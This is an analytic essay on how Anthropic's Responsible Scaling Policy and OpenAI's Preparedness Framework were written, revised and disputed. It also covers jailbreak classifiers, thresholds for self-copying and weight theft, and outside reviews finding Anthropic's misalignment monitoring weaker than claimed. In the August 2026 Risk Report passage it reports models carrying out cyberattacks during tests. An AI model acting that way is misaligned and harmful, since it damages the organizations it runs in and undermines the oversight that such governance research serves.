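If those three months ended with publication, they began in mid-June 2023, while companies were negotiating the White House commitments. In that case, Anthropic wrote most of its policy during the surge, based on an idea that was at least nine months old.

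The policy shows some direct government influence. In version 1.0, Anthropic said it designed its commitments in the spirit of Christiano and ARC Evals' framework, "as well as emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US. It also noted its ASL-2 rules for using models overlapped substantially with the White House commitments. But those rules mostly describe what Anthropic was already doing, and no official is known to have asked for the ASL-3 thresholds or the promise to pause.

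A footnote in the METR proposal looks at first like more evidence of government pressure. It cites a press release from a California state senator, a speech by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and Anthropic's announcement. The press release is apparently *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, about a bill to make AI labs "practice responsible scaling". The bill would require labs to test their most advanced models and tell the state how they planned to respond to any risks they found.

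ARC Evals attached the footnote to a sentence saying that it had been consulting with several parties on RSPs. If the senator and the minister were among those parties, they may well have got the idea from the researchers. Barnes's advertisement had described the same kind of commitment a year earlier, which makes this more likely. Politicians could still have encouraged Anthropic to publish by showing interest, but they probably did not supply the idea.

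Anthropic came closest to naming a government as the cause in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer to the UK's request for safety policies before Bletchley. *Responsible Capability Scaling* begins by welcoming the British government's support for this kind of policy. It then says that Anthropic agrees such a policy is key to managing risks and wants all frontier developers to adopt one. The next sentence begins, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy".

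"This" could refer to the British government's support or to Anthropic's own beliefs and its hope that others would follow. The second reading fits the grammar better, because the preceding sentence is about Anthropic's views. It also fits the co-founders' story that they wanted other companies to adopt the policy from the start. Even on the first reading, Anthropic was explaining only why it published the policy, and it was writing to a government it had reason to please.

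Anthropic would probably have written some version of the RSP without the 2023 surge of attention to AI risk. Researchers had the idea in September 2022, labs were interested by February 2023, and Anthropic's founders had cared about those risks for years. The company would probably also have published it, since a policy had to be public for rivals to copy it or governments to turn it into law.

The surge may have affected the date more. Barnes's plan was to have standards ready before governments acted, so sudden interest from governments gave the researchers a reason to hurry. Christiano thought ChatGPT had sped up preparation in general, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the autumn of 2023 that the world was preparing for AI "at a much greater rate" than before ChatGPT's release. A summit six weeks away was also a good reason to finish.

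But Anthropic also had a technical deadline. It believed that its next generation of models might reach ASL-3, and that the ASL-3 rules could start to constrain the company within a year or two. It needed a policy about when to stop training before it began a training run that might violate that policy. By the six-month standard, the surge caused the policy's timing only if Anthropic would otherwise have waited until after March 2024. That is possible, but less likely because stronger models were approaching.

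### The dispute over regulation

Many of the sharpest critics of RSPs in 2023 themselves feared an AI catastrophe. Some objected to the name. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a written dialogue from that year, one participant complained that the term assumes a company can scale up responsibly and should normally keep scaling, and preferred "conditional pause commitments".

The same participant thought Anthropic had put off the most important decisions by leaving ASL-4 undefined, and called the policy an IOU. This participant worried that people would stop pressing Anthropic about building dangerous AI, and that the company would then never define ASL-4. The other participant was moderately optimistic and gave Anthropic about a 60% chance of producing ASL-4 tests and some specific safeguards within two years, provided that no model reached ASL-3 first. The critic roughly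 agreed but thought a 40% chance of failure was very bad.

A more political objection was that RSPs would replace laws, because governments wanted to show they were acting on AI and a mild policy that companies had already accepted would let them do so with little effort. Critics also disliked where RSPs placed the burden of proof. Under an RSP, a company may keep scaling until its tests find signs of danger, whereas a stricter law could forbid it to continue until it had shown that the next model was safe.

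Christiano replied that he expected RSPs to make regulation easier, and that he would have serious reservations about them if he thought they made it harder. He expected companies' policies to give legislators tested procedures to draw on, make it normal to think that serious precautions might be necessary, and give the public something specific to criticize. He said that voluntary policies could not be enough, because some companies would not adopt them and nobody would properly oversee those that did. He thought very good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold, but that a competent government that shared his view of the danger would regulate immediately. He thought a lasting global pause, including on the production of AI chips, would reduce the risk further but would be costly and hard to achieve.

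He was also fairly critical of Anthropic's policy. He liked its concrete thresholds and its security standard for ASL-3, but he considered the tests rough and wanted outside audits and independent control over changes to the policy.

Karnofsky answered that if the surge left politicians wanting strong rules, they would treat companies' promises as a minimum and go further, and that if they lost interest, the promises might be the best anyone could get. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the critics' main fear, that companies' promises could themselves cause politicians to lose interest. ARC Evals responded to that fear by editing its proposal on 26 October, a month after publishing it. It added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

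There is little evidence that Anthropic wrote the RSP to escape binding rules. Amodei told governments at Bletchley that such policies were a prototype for regulation, and the promise to pause went beyond the testing and disclosure in the California bill. But Barnes and her colleagues wanted to influence the content of the rules, and Anthropic stood to benefit if the law resembled its policy. The critics could also be right about the effect on governments even if everyone involved sincerely wanted regulation.

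The proposals also depended on public attention to different degrees. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme from the research institute GovAI in which developers would stop work after a model failed certain tests, relied openly on public pressure in its fully voluntary version. ARC Evals and Anthropic relied more on internal commitments, such as board oversight and the rule that unfinished safeguards could block a product.

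One reader who replied to Karnofsky argued that RSPs had made more sense before Hinton spoke out, the Senate held hearings and the British prime minister organized a summit. The reader thought there was now enough political interest for safety researchers to ask for stricter laws instead of modest promises. If that is right, the surge had made the researchers' plan look too cautious before most companies adopted it.

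## How Anthropic removed its commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise to stop training and releasing stronger models whenever the company's safeguards fell behind. The promise had lasted 29 months, and Anthropic never had to pause under it. The company had loosened the rules around it three times during that period.

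### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic kept the promise to pause in version 2.0, in October 2024, but gave itself more freedom in deciding when it applied. Version 1.0 had specified tests in advance, which were meant to raise the alarm at a sixth of the danger level. Version 2.0 required a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise needless alarms, and that nobody could yet calculate the right safety margin. Early signs of self-replication now led only to more testing and faster preparation, instead of stronger safeguards.

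Anthropic also admitted to lapses under version 1.0. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, and it had not designed the tests in one area around the one-sixth margin. It judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, and few companies would have mentioned a three-day delay. But it responded to the delay by doubling the time allowed between tests, from three months to six.

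In version 2.1, in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for ASL-4 by the time it had built a model that needed ASL-3. A critic had complained about this "IOU" in 2023. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs with moderate resources, and it split its threshold for automating AI research in two. But GovAI notes that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

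Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025, days before Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The company narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, excluding sophisticated insiders and any insiders working for a state. It argued that the main danger at this level was many people getting help with weapons, and that a widely usable jailbreak was more likely to cause this than an employee stealing the weights. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic could have made it when it wrote the stricter standard. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, recalls that some people thought ASL-3 meant stopping even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic therefore seems to have fitted the standard at least partly to what it could manage before the release.

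| Version | Pause | ASL-4 | Security | Outside review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Kept, with a broader exception for careless competitors | Still undefined | ASL-3 describes a result to achieve, with fewer specific measures | Outside experts comment on Anthropic's assessments |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Kept | No longer promises to define its tests in advance | New thresholds that call for more than ASL-3 | No change |
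| 2.2 (May 2025) | Kept | No change | ASL-3 excludes sophisticated and state-controlled insiders | No change |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Removed, except in two situations | Dropped, along with all future levels | Keeps ASL-3; protection against states becomes advice to the industry | Required only for a very capable model whose risk report Anthropic has heavily redacted |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | Anthropic states that it may still choose to pause | No change | No change | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand a review and must approve the reviewers |

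### What the policy achieved

By Anthropic's account, the policy's main success was a set of defenses against people who want help with chemical and biological weapons. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic improved its classifiers, AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak if the policy had never existed. Researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because of the policy, and the rest of the company had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, or decided who deserved an exemption. Because the company had publicly declared the goal, colleagues with other priorities found it harder to refuse.

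Even Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in a comment on Karnofsky's essay that someone could probably still jailbreak any model with about ten hours of work, and that this would hardly slow down anyone serious about building a weapon. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

The policy had a more mixed effect on security. It led Anthropic to limit how fast data can leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a model's weights. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable bet, but he worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would also protect against other attacks.

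Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works well when it is ambitious but achievable. Blocking jailbreaks for a few kinds of weapon turned out to be achievable, but ASL-4 did not, because people understood it to mean protecting the weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well need that protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it by then without pausing or drastically slowing development. Otherwise, the company could try long shots that would probably waste effort, or improve its security gradually and hope the requirement didn't apply soon.

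### What replaced the pause

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated the measures it will take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The two lists differ most for models that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic thinks every developer of such a model should make a strong argument that even a powerful state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require about Security Level 4 on the research organization RAND's scale, a level meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, and systematically test how its models behave. It also promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections.

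Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could relax them if competitors were careless. GovAI points out that Anthropic now starts from looser requirements and will tighten them if competitors are careful or far behind.

Anthropic publishes its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments" but promises to grade itself on. One goal was to find jailbreaks with an internal method at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic met this goal in early October 2026, ahead of its 1 January 2027 deadline, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports a newer goal, to propose policies on how fast AI development should go.

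Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the company's public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks, and in it Anthropic explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining danger. The company can justify going ahead with a dangerous model mainly on the grounds that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, but then its board and the trust must approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

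Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until it can strongly argue that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. If a competitor has one better safeguard that would be easy to copy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

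This leaves out the situation that is probably most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic warns that it often won't know which situation it is in.

Anthropic also changed the meaning of "highly capable". In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. By July, in version 3.4, Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling is a demanding standard because progress compounds. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two such years in one would bring an 81-fold gain.

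Anthropic also decided in July that the threshold would not apply if AI dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed progress by the same amount. It wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and in this case overall progress would be steady. But a company in this position would be relying heavily on its models for research, and neither the promises to delay nor the requirement for outside review would apply.

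### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's

Anthropic blamed the change on a combination of three problems. The first was that its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large trial of laboratory work to find out more, but the results were unclear. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but an uncertain result was little use for that.

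The second problem was an "anti-regulatory political climate". Governments had moved slowly and come to care more about competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States. The third problem was that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND, which judged that the highest of its own security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

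Karnofsky ranked the reasons differently. He wrote that the revision was "first and foremost" about correcting design flaws, not a response to discovering that sufficient regulation was unlikely, which was "not a very recent update". One flaw was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to underestimate its models. If it announced that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which would greatly harm the company and, he thought, bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic reached any unreasonable conclusions.

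This was a realistic worry. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

If Karnofsky is right, fading pressure explains less of the change than the company suggested in its announcement. The dates partly support him. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before publication, so political events in early 2026 can't have started it. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, said the first discussions widely open to staff took place in January 2025. But in that same month, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time. The timing therefore fits the change of government about as well as it fits the arrival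 of Karnofsky, who disliked the old design.

The two explanations also overlap. Karnofsky's main objection to a lone pause was that it would hurt Anthropic a lot while its competitors carried on. That is a serious flaw only if nothing makes the competitors stop too, and a law was the most obvious way to make them. In a footnote, he recalls that companies first adopted these policies when the prospects for aggressive regulation were near their peak, and that anyone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected a very different 2026. Anthropic would probably have written some policy without the 2023 surge, but the surge may have made a strict one look more sensible than it turned out to be.

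Some of the flaws, such as the unclear test results and the temptation to read them favorably, would have existed under any government. The approach of more capable models also mattered, because a promise to pause over a distant danger required little of Anthropic in 2023, but by 2026 the company expected that it might soon have to pause. This counts against the idea that advances in the models sustained the pledge. If they had, we would expect the promise to hold or tighten as the danger came closer.

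Weaker government pressure was therefore probably a necessary part of the cause, because Anthropic no longer expected governments to make its competitors accept similar limits. The usual explanation, a lack of scrutiny, does not fit, since Anthropic announced the change openly and most press coverage treated it as a retreat.

### The dispute over broken promises

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, criticized Anthropic for breaking promises that people had relied on. He argued that this would make it harder to trust the company or to negotiate agreements between labs and governments. He did not argue that Anthropic should have kept the old policy, and he welcomed its honesty in announcing the change before it had to break the rules.

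Habryka gave the most specific evidence that people had relied on the commitment. He recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the weights from state hackers. He had told them that such protection was unachievable, and they had dismissed his view. He also cited an exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the person evidently hadn't read it, and quoted the sentence in bold: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them.

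Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to pause to dismiss critics and recruit people who cared about safety. He also thought they had used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict laws. Critics of these policies had feared something similar in 2023. Thomas replied that the aim had been the opposite, to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them. He said this had failed partly because political will changed. But he conceded that Anthropic's early text and many employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, which he called "pretty poor judgement".

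Defenders of the change usually say that the policy always had escape clauses. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. Version 1.0 did allow revision, but the warning about other developers is harder to find there. That version made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", which would not have covered an ordinary competitor with mediocre safeguards.

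Anthropic broadened the exception in version 2.0, thirteen months later. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would admit the overall danger and invest in making the case for regulation to the US government. Karnofsky's description fits both this clause and the general proposal he helped ARC Evals write in 2023, which may be why he remembers the exception as always having existed. But Anthropic's own policy was much firmer between September 2023 and October 2024. Mowshowitz adds that even version 2.0 required someone else to reach the dangerous level first, whereas version 3.0 allows Anthropic to be the first.

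Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed the rewrite for GovAI, disliked it at first but came to view it more favorably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they saw no benefit in keeping a promise that Anthropic would not follow. Keeping the promise and then invoking the exception would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. They valued the reports on internal models, which no other frontier company published in a structured way, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place.

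They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report admitting high risk would attract less attention than a broken promise to pause. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They suggested that Anthropic could also have committed to things within its control, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals. Their comparison of the texts also shows that the policy no longer mentioned cyber operations. This omission soon looked unfortunate, although cyberattacks had never been a formal category, only an ability under assessment.

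### Outside reviews and the pause of November 2026

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed two unreleased models stronger than its best public one. It also raised its rating for one category of risk, which includes AI tampering with an organization's systems, from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the increase to recent incidents in which Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during tests.

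In its case against a catastrophe caused by misaligned models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably lack strong abilities that they could use covertly, that their known misbehavior would do little harm, and that severe, hidden misalignment is very unlikely. If such misalignment exists anyway, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument.

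METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason will weaken first, since each new model is more capable than the last. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

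Beth Barnes, the third reviewer, was judging Anthropic's measurements four years after her job advertisement, but she had no power to make the company act on the result. The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The policy's formal review process would give reviewers much more freedom to publish, but Anthropic's models had not yet triggered it.

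METR had more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in mid-July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold by then. Two weeks after the review was published, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

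Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay in training as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that companies needed to slow down.

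In November, nine months after giving up its promise to hold models back, Anthropic did hold models back. It had never paused while the promise was in force. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. The events of November don't clearly prove him wrong, because Anthropic may have acted for reasons outside the policy. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company resumes too soon, because it has not named a test result that would start or end a pause. In version 3.4 it wrote only that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

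## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

On 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its RSP, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework. Like Anthropic, OpenAI promised to hold back models whose dangers it had not contained, then rewrote the promise as its models got closer to the thresholds.

### From the October team to the December document

On 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit, OpenAI said it was building a team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, to test models for catastrophic risks and write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". In the announcement, OpenAI cited both the White House commitments and the summit. It also mentioned the team in its update for the summit.

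The British government had asked companies for their safety policies. Anthropic had one to send, but OpenAI could send only a plan to write one. The summit therefore explains the date of OpenAI's announcement well, but it explains the framework itself less well, because OpenAI published the framework well after the summit and five months before the next one.

The December date also falls a month after OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back. The crisis can't have prompted the framework, because OpenAI had promised a policy three weeks before the firing, but it may have affected the text. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promises directors the relevant documents "without needing to proactively ask", and two of the directors who fired Altman later complained about his candor. The similarity could easily be a coincidence.

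It is unclear when the drafting began. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) told a Senate forum on 6 December that the Preparedness team was driving the company's work on catastrophic risk. In *Preparedness @ OpenAl*, a talk dated three days later, Madry (2023) still described it as a new team he was building. The framework looks unfinished, since OpenAI labeled it a beta, called its thresholds "speculative", and used placeholders such as "X% vs Y%" in its sample scorecard.

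OpenAI credited organizations that had already published Responsible Scaling Policies, but it linked to the general proposal by ARC Evals (now METR) rather than to Anthropic's policy. It gave the same credit in May 2026, writing in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its approach drew on the proposal "first introduced by METR". OpenAI may have preferred to credit a research group over a rival, but it also knew the group well, because ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 before its release.

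I think the surge explains the October announcement, and that ARC Evals' proposal and Anthropic's example explain most of the framework's form. Anthropic would probably have published some policy even without the surge, and OpenAI would then have lacked a policy when its close rival had one. So the surge was less clearly necessary for the framework than for the White House commitments.

### How the first version worked

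OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk and rated each one low, medium, high or critical.

| Risk | Medium | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers more than twice as fast at key tasks | Finds valuable ways into well-defended systems without human help | Does this across all software, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps experts make a known weapon | Helps people with basic training make one, or helps experts develop a new threat | Helps anyone make a known weapon, or helps experts develop a highly dangerous new one |
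| Persuasion | Matches a typical newspaper opinion piece | Matches someone able to change opinion across a country | Convinces almost anyone to act against their own interest |
| Autonomy | Completes chains of actions, such as renting a server | Does open-ended research tasks on a company's AI code | Survives and copies itself, steals its own weights, or does AI research entirely alone |

OpenAI rated each model twice for each risk, once before adding safeguards and once after. If the first rating was high, OpenAI had to protect the model against theft. It could release the model only if the second rating was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

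OpenAI gives the example of a newly trained model that turns out to be highly persuasive. In this example, the company stops the release, adds safeguards, and repeats the tests on the safeguarded model. It releases the model once the rating has fallen to medium and, if a qualified outside auditor can be found, that auditor has confirmed the result.

OpenAI promised to test its models whenever effective compute had more than doubled, twice as often as Anthropic, which had promised to test after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's Preparedness team would report monthly to a Safety Advisory Group made up of people from across the company. The group would make recommendations, the chief executive would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. Management could also decide without the group, so the group could not block anything.

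The board's power to overrule management was the strongest check in the document. But the directors had just fired the chief executive and failed to keep him out, and three of the four who voted to fire him had left the board. OpenAI was also less willing than Anthropic to publicize the possibility of a pause. It described stopping work on a model as a "last resort (but potentially necessary)".

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

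OpenAI published version 2 on 15 April 2025. The main differences between the texts are these:

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks tracked | The four above | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself |
| Levels | Four | High and Critical |
| Release | Rated medium or lower with safeguards | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
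| Further development | Rated high or lower with safeguards | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Testing | Before, during and after training | Before release, and during training if forecasts suggest a severe risk |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the results | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a model warrants them and they are available and feasible |
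| Careless rivals | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |

OpenAI's old limit of medium risk applied to a model's rating after safeguards, so the company could already have released a model with high-risk abilities if safeguards had lowered its rating to medium or below. Fortune (2025) made the policy change sound larger than it was by reporting that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with safeguards.

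OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) changed how the company decides that it has contained a model's risks. Under the old rule, OpenAI ran the same capability tests again with the safeguards on. The company called this approach "flawed" in the new framework, and I think it was right. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will get a low score, even if someone could still get the answers with a good jailbreak. Finding and banning dangerous users, on the other hand, lowers the risk without changing the score. Under the new rule, staff list the ways harm could happen, match each one to safeguards, and test whether those safeguards work.

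This is better engineering but a weaker promise. "Medium" had a definition that an outsider could compare with published results. OpenAI set no level of confidence for "sufficiently minimize", and its own management decides when the safeguards are sufficient. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, similarly thought the new version had a more sensible structure and was much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company, but that its vagueness about safeguards meant it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI said it dropped the lower levels because they had not been "operationally involved" in the work, which is an odd description of "medium", since that was the limit for release.

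OpenAI said it dropped persuasion from the list because it did not meet new criteria for what to track. One criterion was that a capability could plausibly cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Another was that the harm would be immediate or irreparable. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules against political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations, and that much of the problem needed solutions from society as a whole. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that society had a role. But OpenAI had earlier defined critical persuasion as the ability to talk almost anyone into acting against their interest, and he argued that a model with that ability could surely cause severe harm, which a ban on campaigning would do little to prevent.

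Persuasion was also the tracked risk closest to what voters and journalists worried about. When OpenAI ran a public contest in 2023 for ideas about catastrophic misuse, about 70% of entrants emphasized it. If OpenAI had included the category partly to reassure the public, it had less reason to keep it by 2025, but there is no direct evidence of that motive. European rules then brought the subject back. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its duties under Californian and EU law, includes "harmful manipulation" as a category. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and does not define levels of ability for it, though it does for weapons and cyberattacks.

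### The clause on rivals

OpenAI also added a clause that lets it relax its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release makes the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, so strict safeguards on its own model would prevent less harm. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival did, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share evidence of this.

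These conditions are stricter than they looked in the headlines. Anthropic had broadened its own exception for careless competitors six months earlier, and OpenAI's usefully adds a requirement that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. But the difference could be tiny. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts to misuse a model and the rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could weaken its own to 61% and still be more protective. Only its judgment about overall risk would prevent this, and several companies could each judge that their own model adds little to a danger the others have already created.

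For its most dangerous release so far, GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI argued that its own safeguards were good enough and did not rely on the clause.

### Why OpenAI rewrote the framework in 2025

OpenAI's stated reasons were mostly technical. New methods for training models to reason had let OpenAI improve its models more often, sometimes without a major training run, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up. It also said that it was "on the cusp" of models that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and that earlier models had been too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards.

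The second reason fits what happened next. In June 2025, two months after the rewrite, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. The rule about release had barely constrained OpenAI until then, and the company changed it just before it would have started to matter. Anthropic similarly narrowed its security standard days before it first had to meet it. OpenAI probably changed the rule both to avoid a burden and because people only look hard at a rule when they are about to use it.

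Rivals clearly influenced the framework's content. OpenAI noted that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework had helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. It also mentioned the growing number of companies building frontier models, and the clause on rivals would make no sense without them. There is less evidence that public mood influenced the framework. Policymakers in Washington had become less interested in AI safety by April 2025, which made a looser promise easier to publish, but the timing can be explained in other ways.

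The rewrite clarified the framework and weakened it, though a few parts became stronger. Under the first version, OpenAI could keep developing a model with Critical abilities if safeguards brought its rating down to High. Version 2 instead requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. It also lowered the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, from finding flaws across "all software projects" to finding them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". However, it no longer treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive as a reason to stop, and moved that ability to a list of research subjects.

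### Disputes over compliance

The first complaint was that OpenAI rushed its testing. A whistleblower said the company spent only a week testing GPT-4o, the first major release under the framework. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. The framework, like the White House commitments, set no minimum time for testing. The whistleblower also said that OpenAI planned the launch party before the results were in, which is more damaging because it suggests that nobody expected the tests to stop the release.

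The second dispute was about publication. On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card. It said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The next day, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release". The two statements are consistent only because OpenAI decides which of its models are at the frontier. GPT-4.1 was better at programming than GPT-4o, for which OpenAI had published a system card.

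A third dispute raised the possibility of a legal penalty. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment before a model rated High in cybersecurity was used widely inside the company, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, which it didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

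Different parts of version 2 support each side. OpenAI attached no condition about autonomy to the list of required safeguards, which favors the Midas Project. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears only beside that list, in the description of the risk. But in a separate table, OpenAI listed a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in models that are also rated High, which fits its explanation. I find the Midas Project's reading more natural, since people normally look for requirements in the list of requirements, but OpenAI's reading is not absurd.

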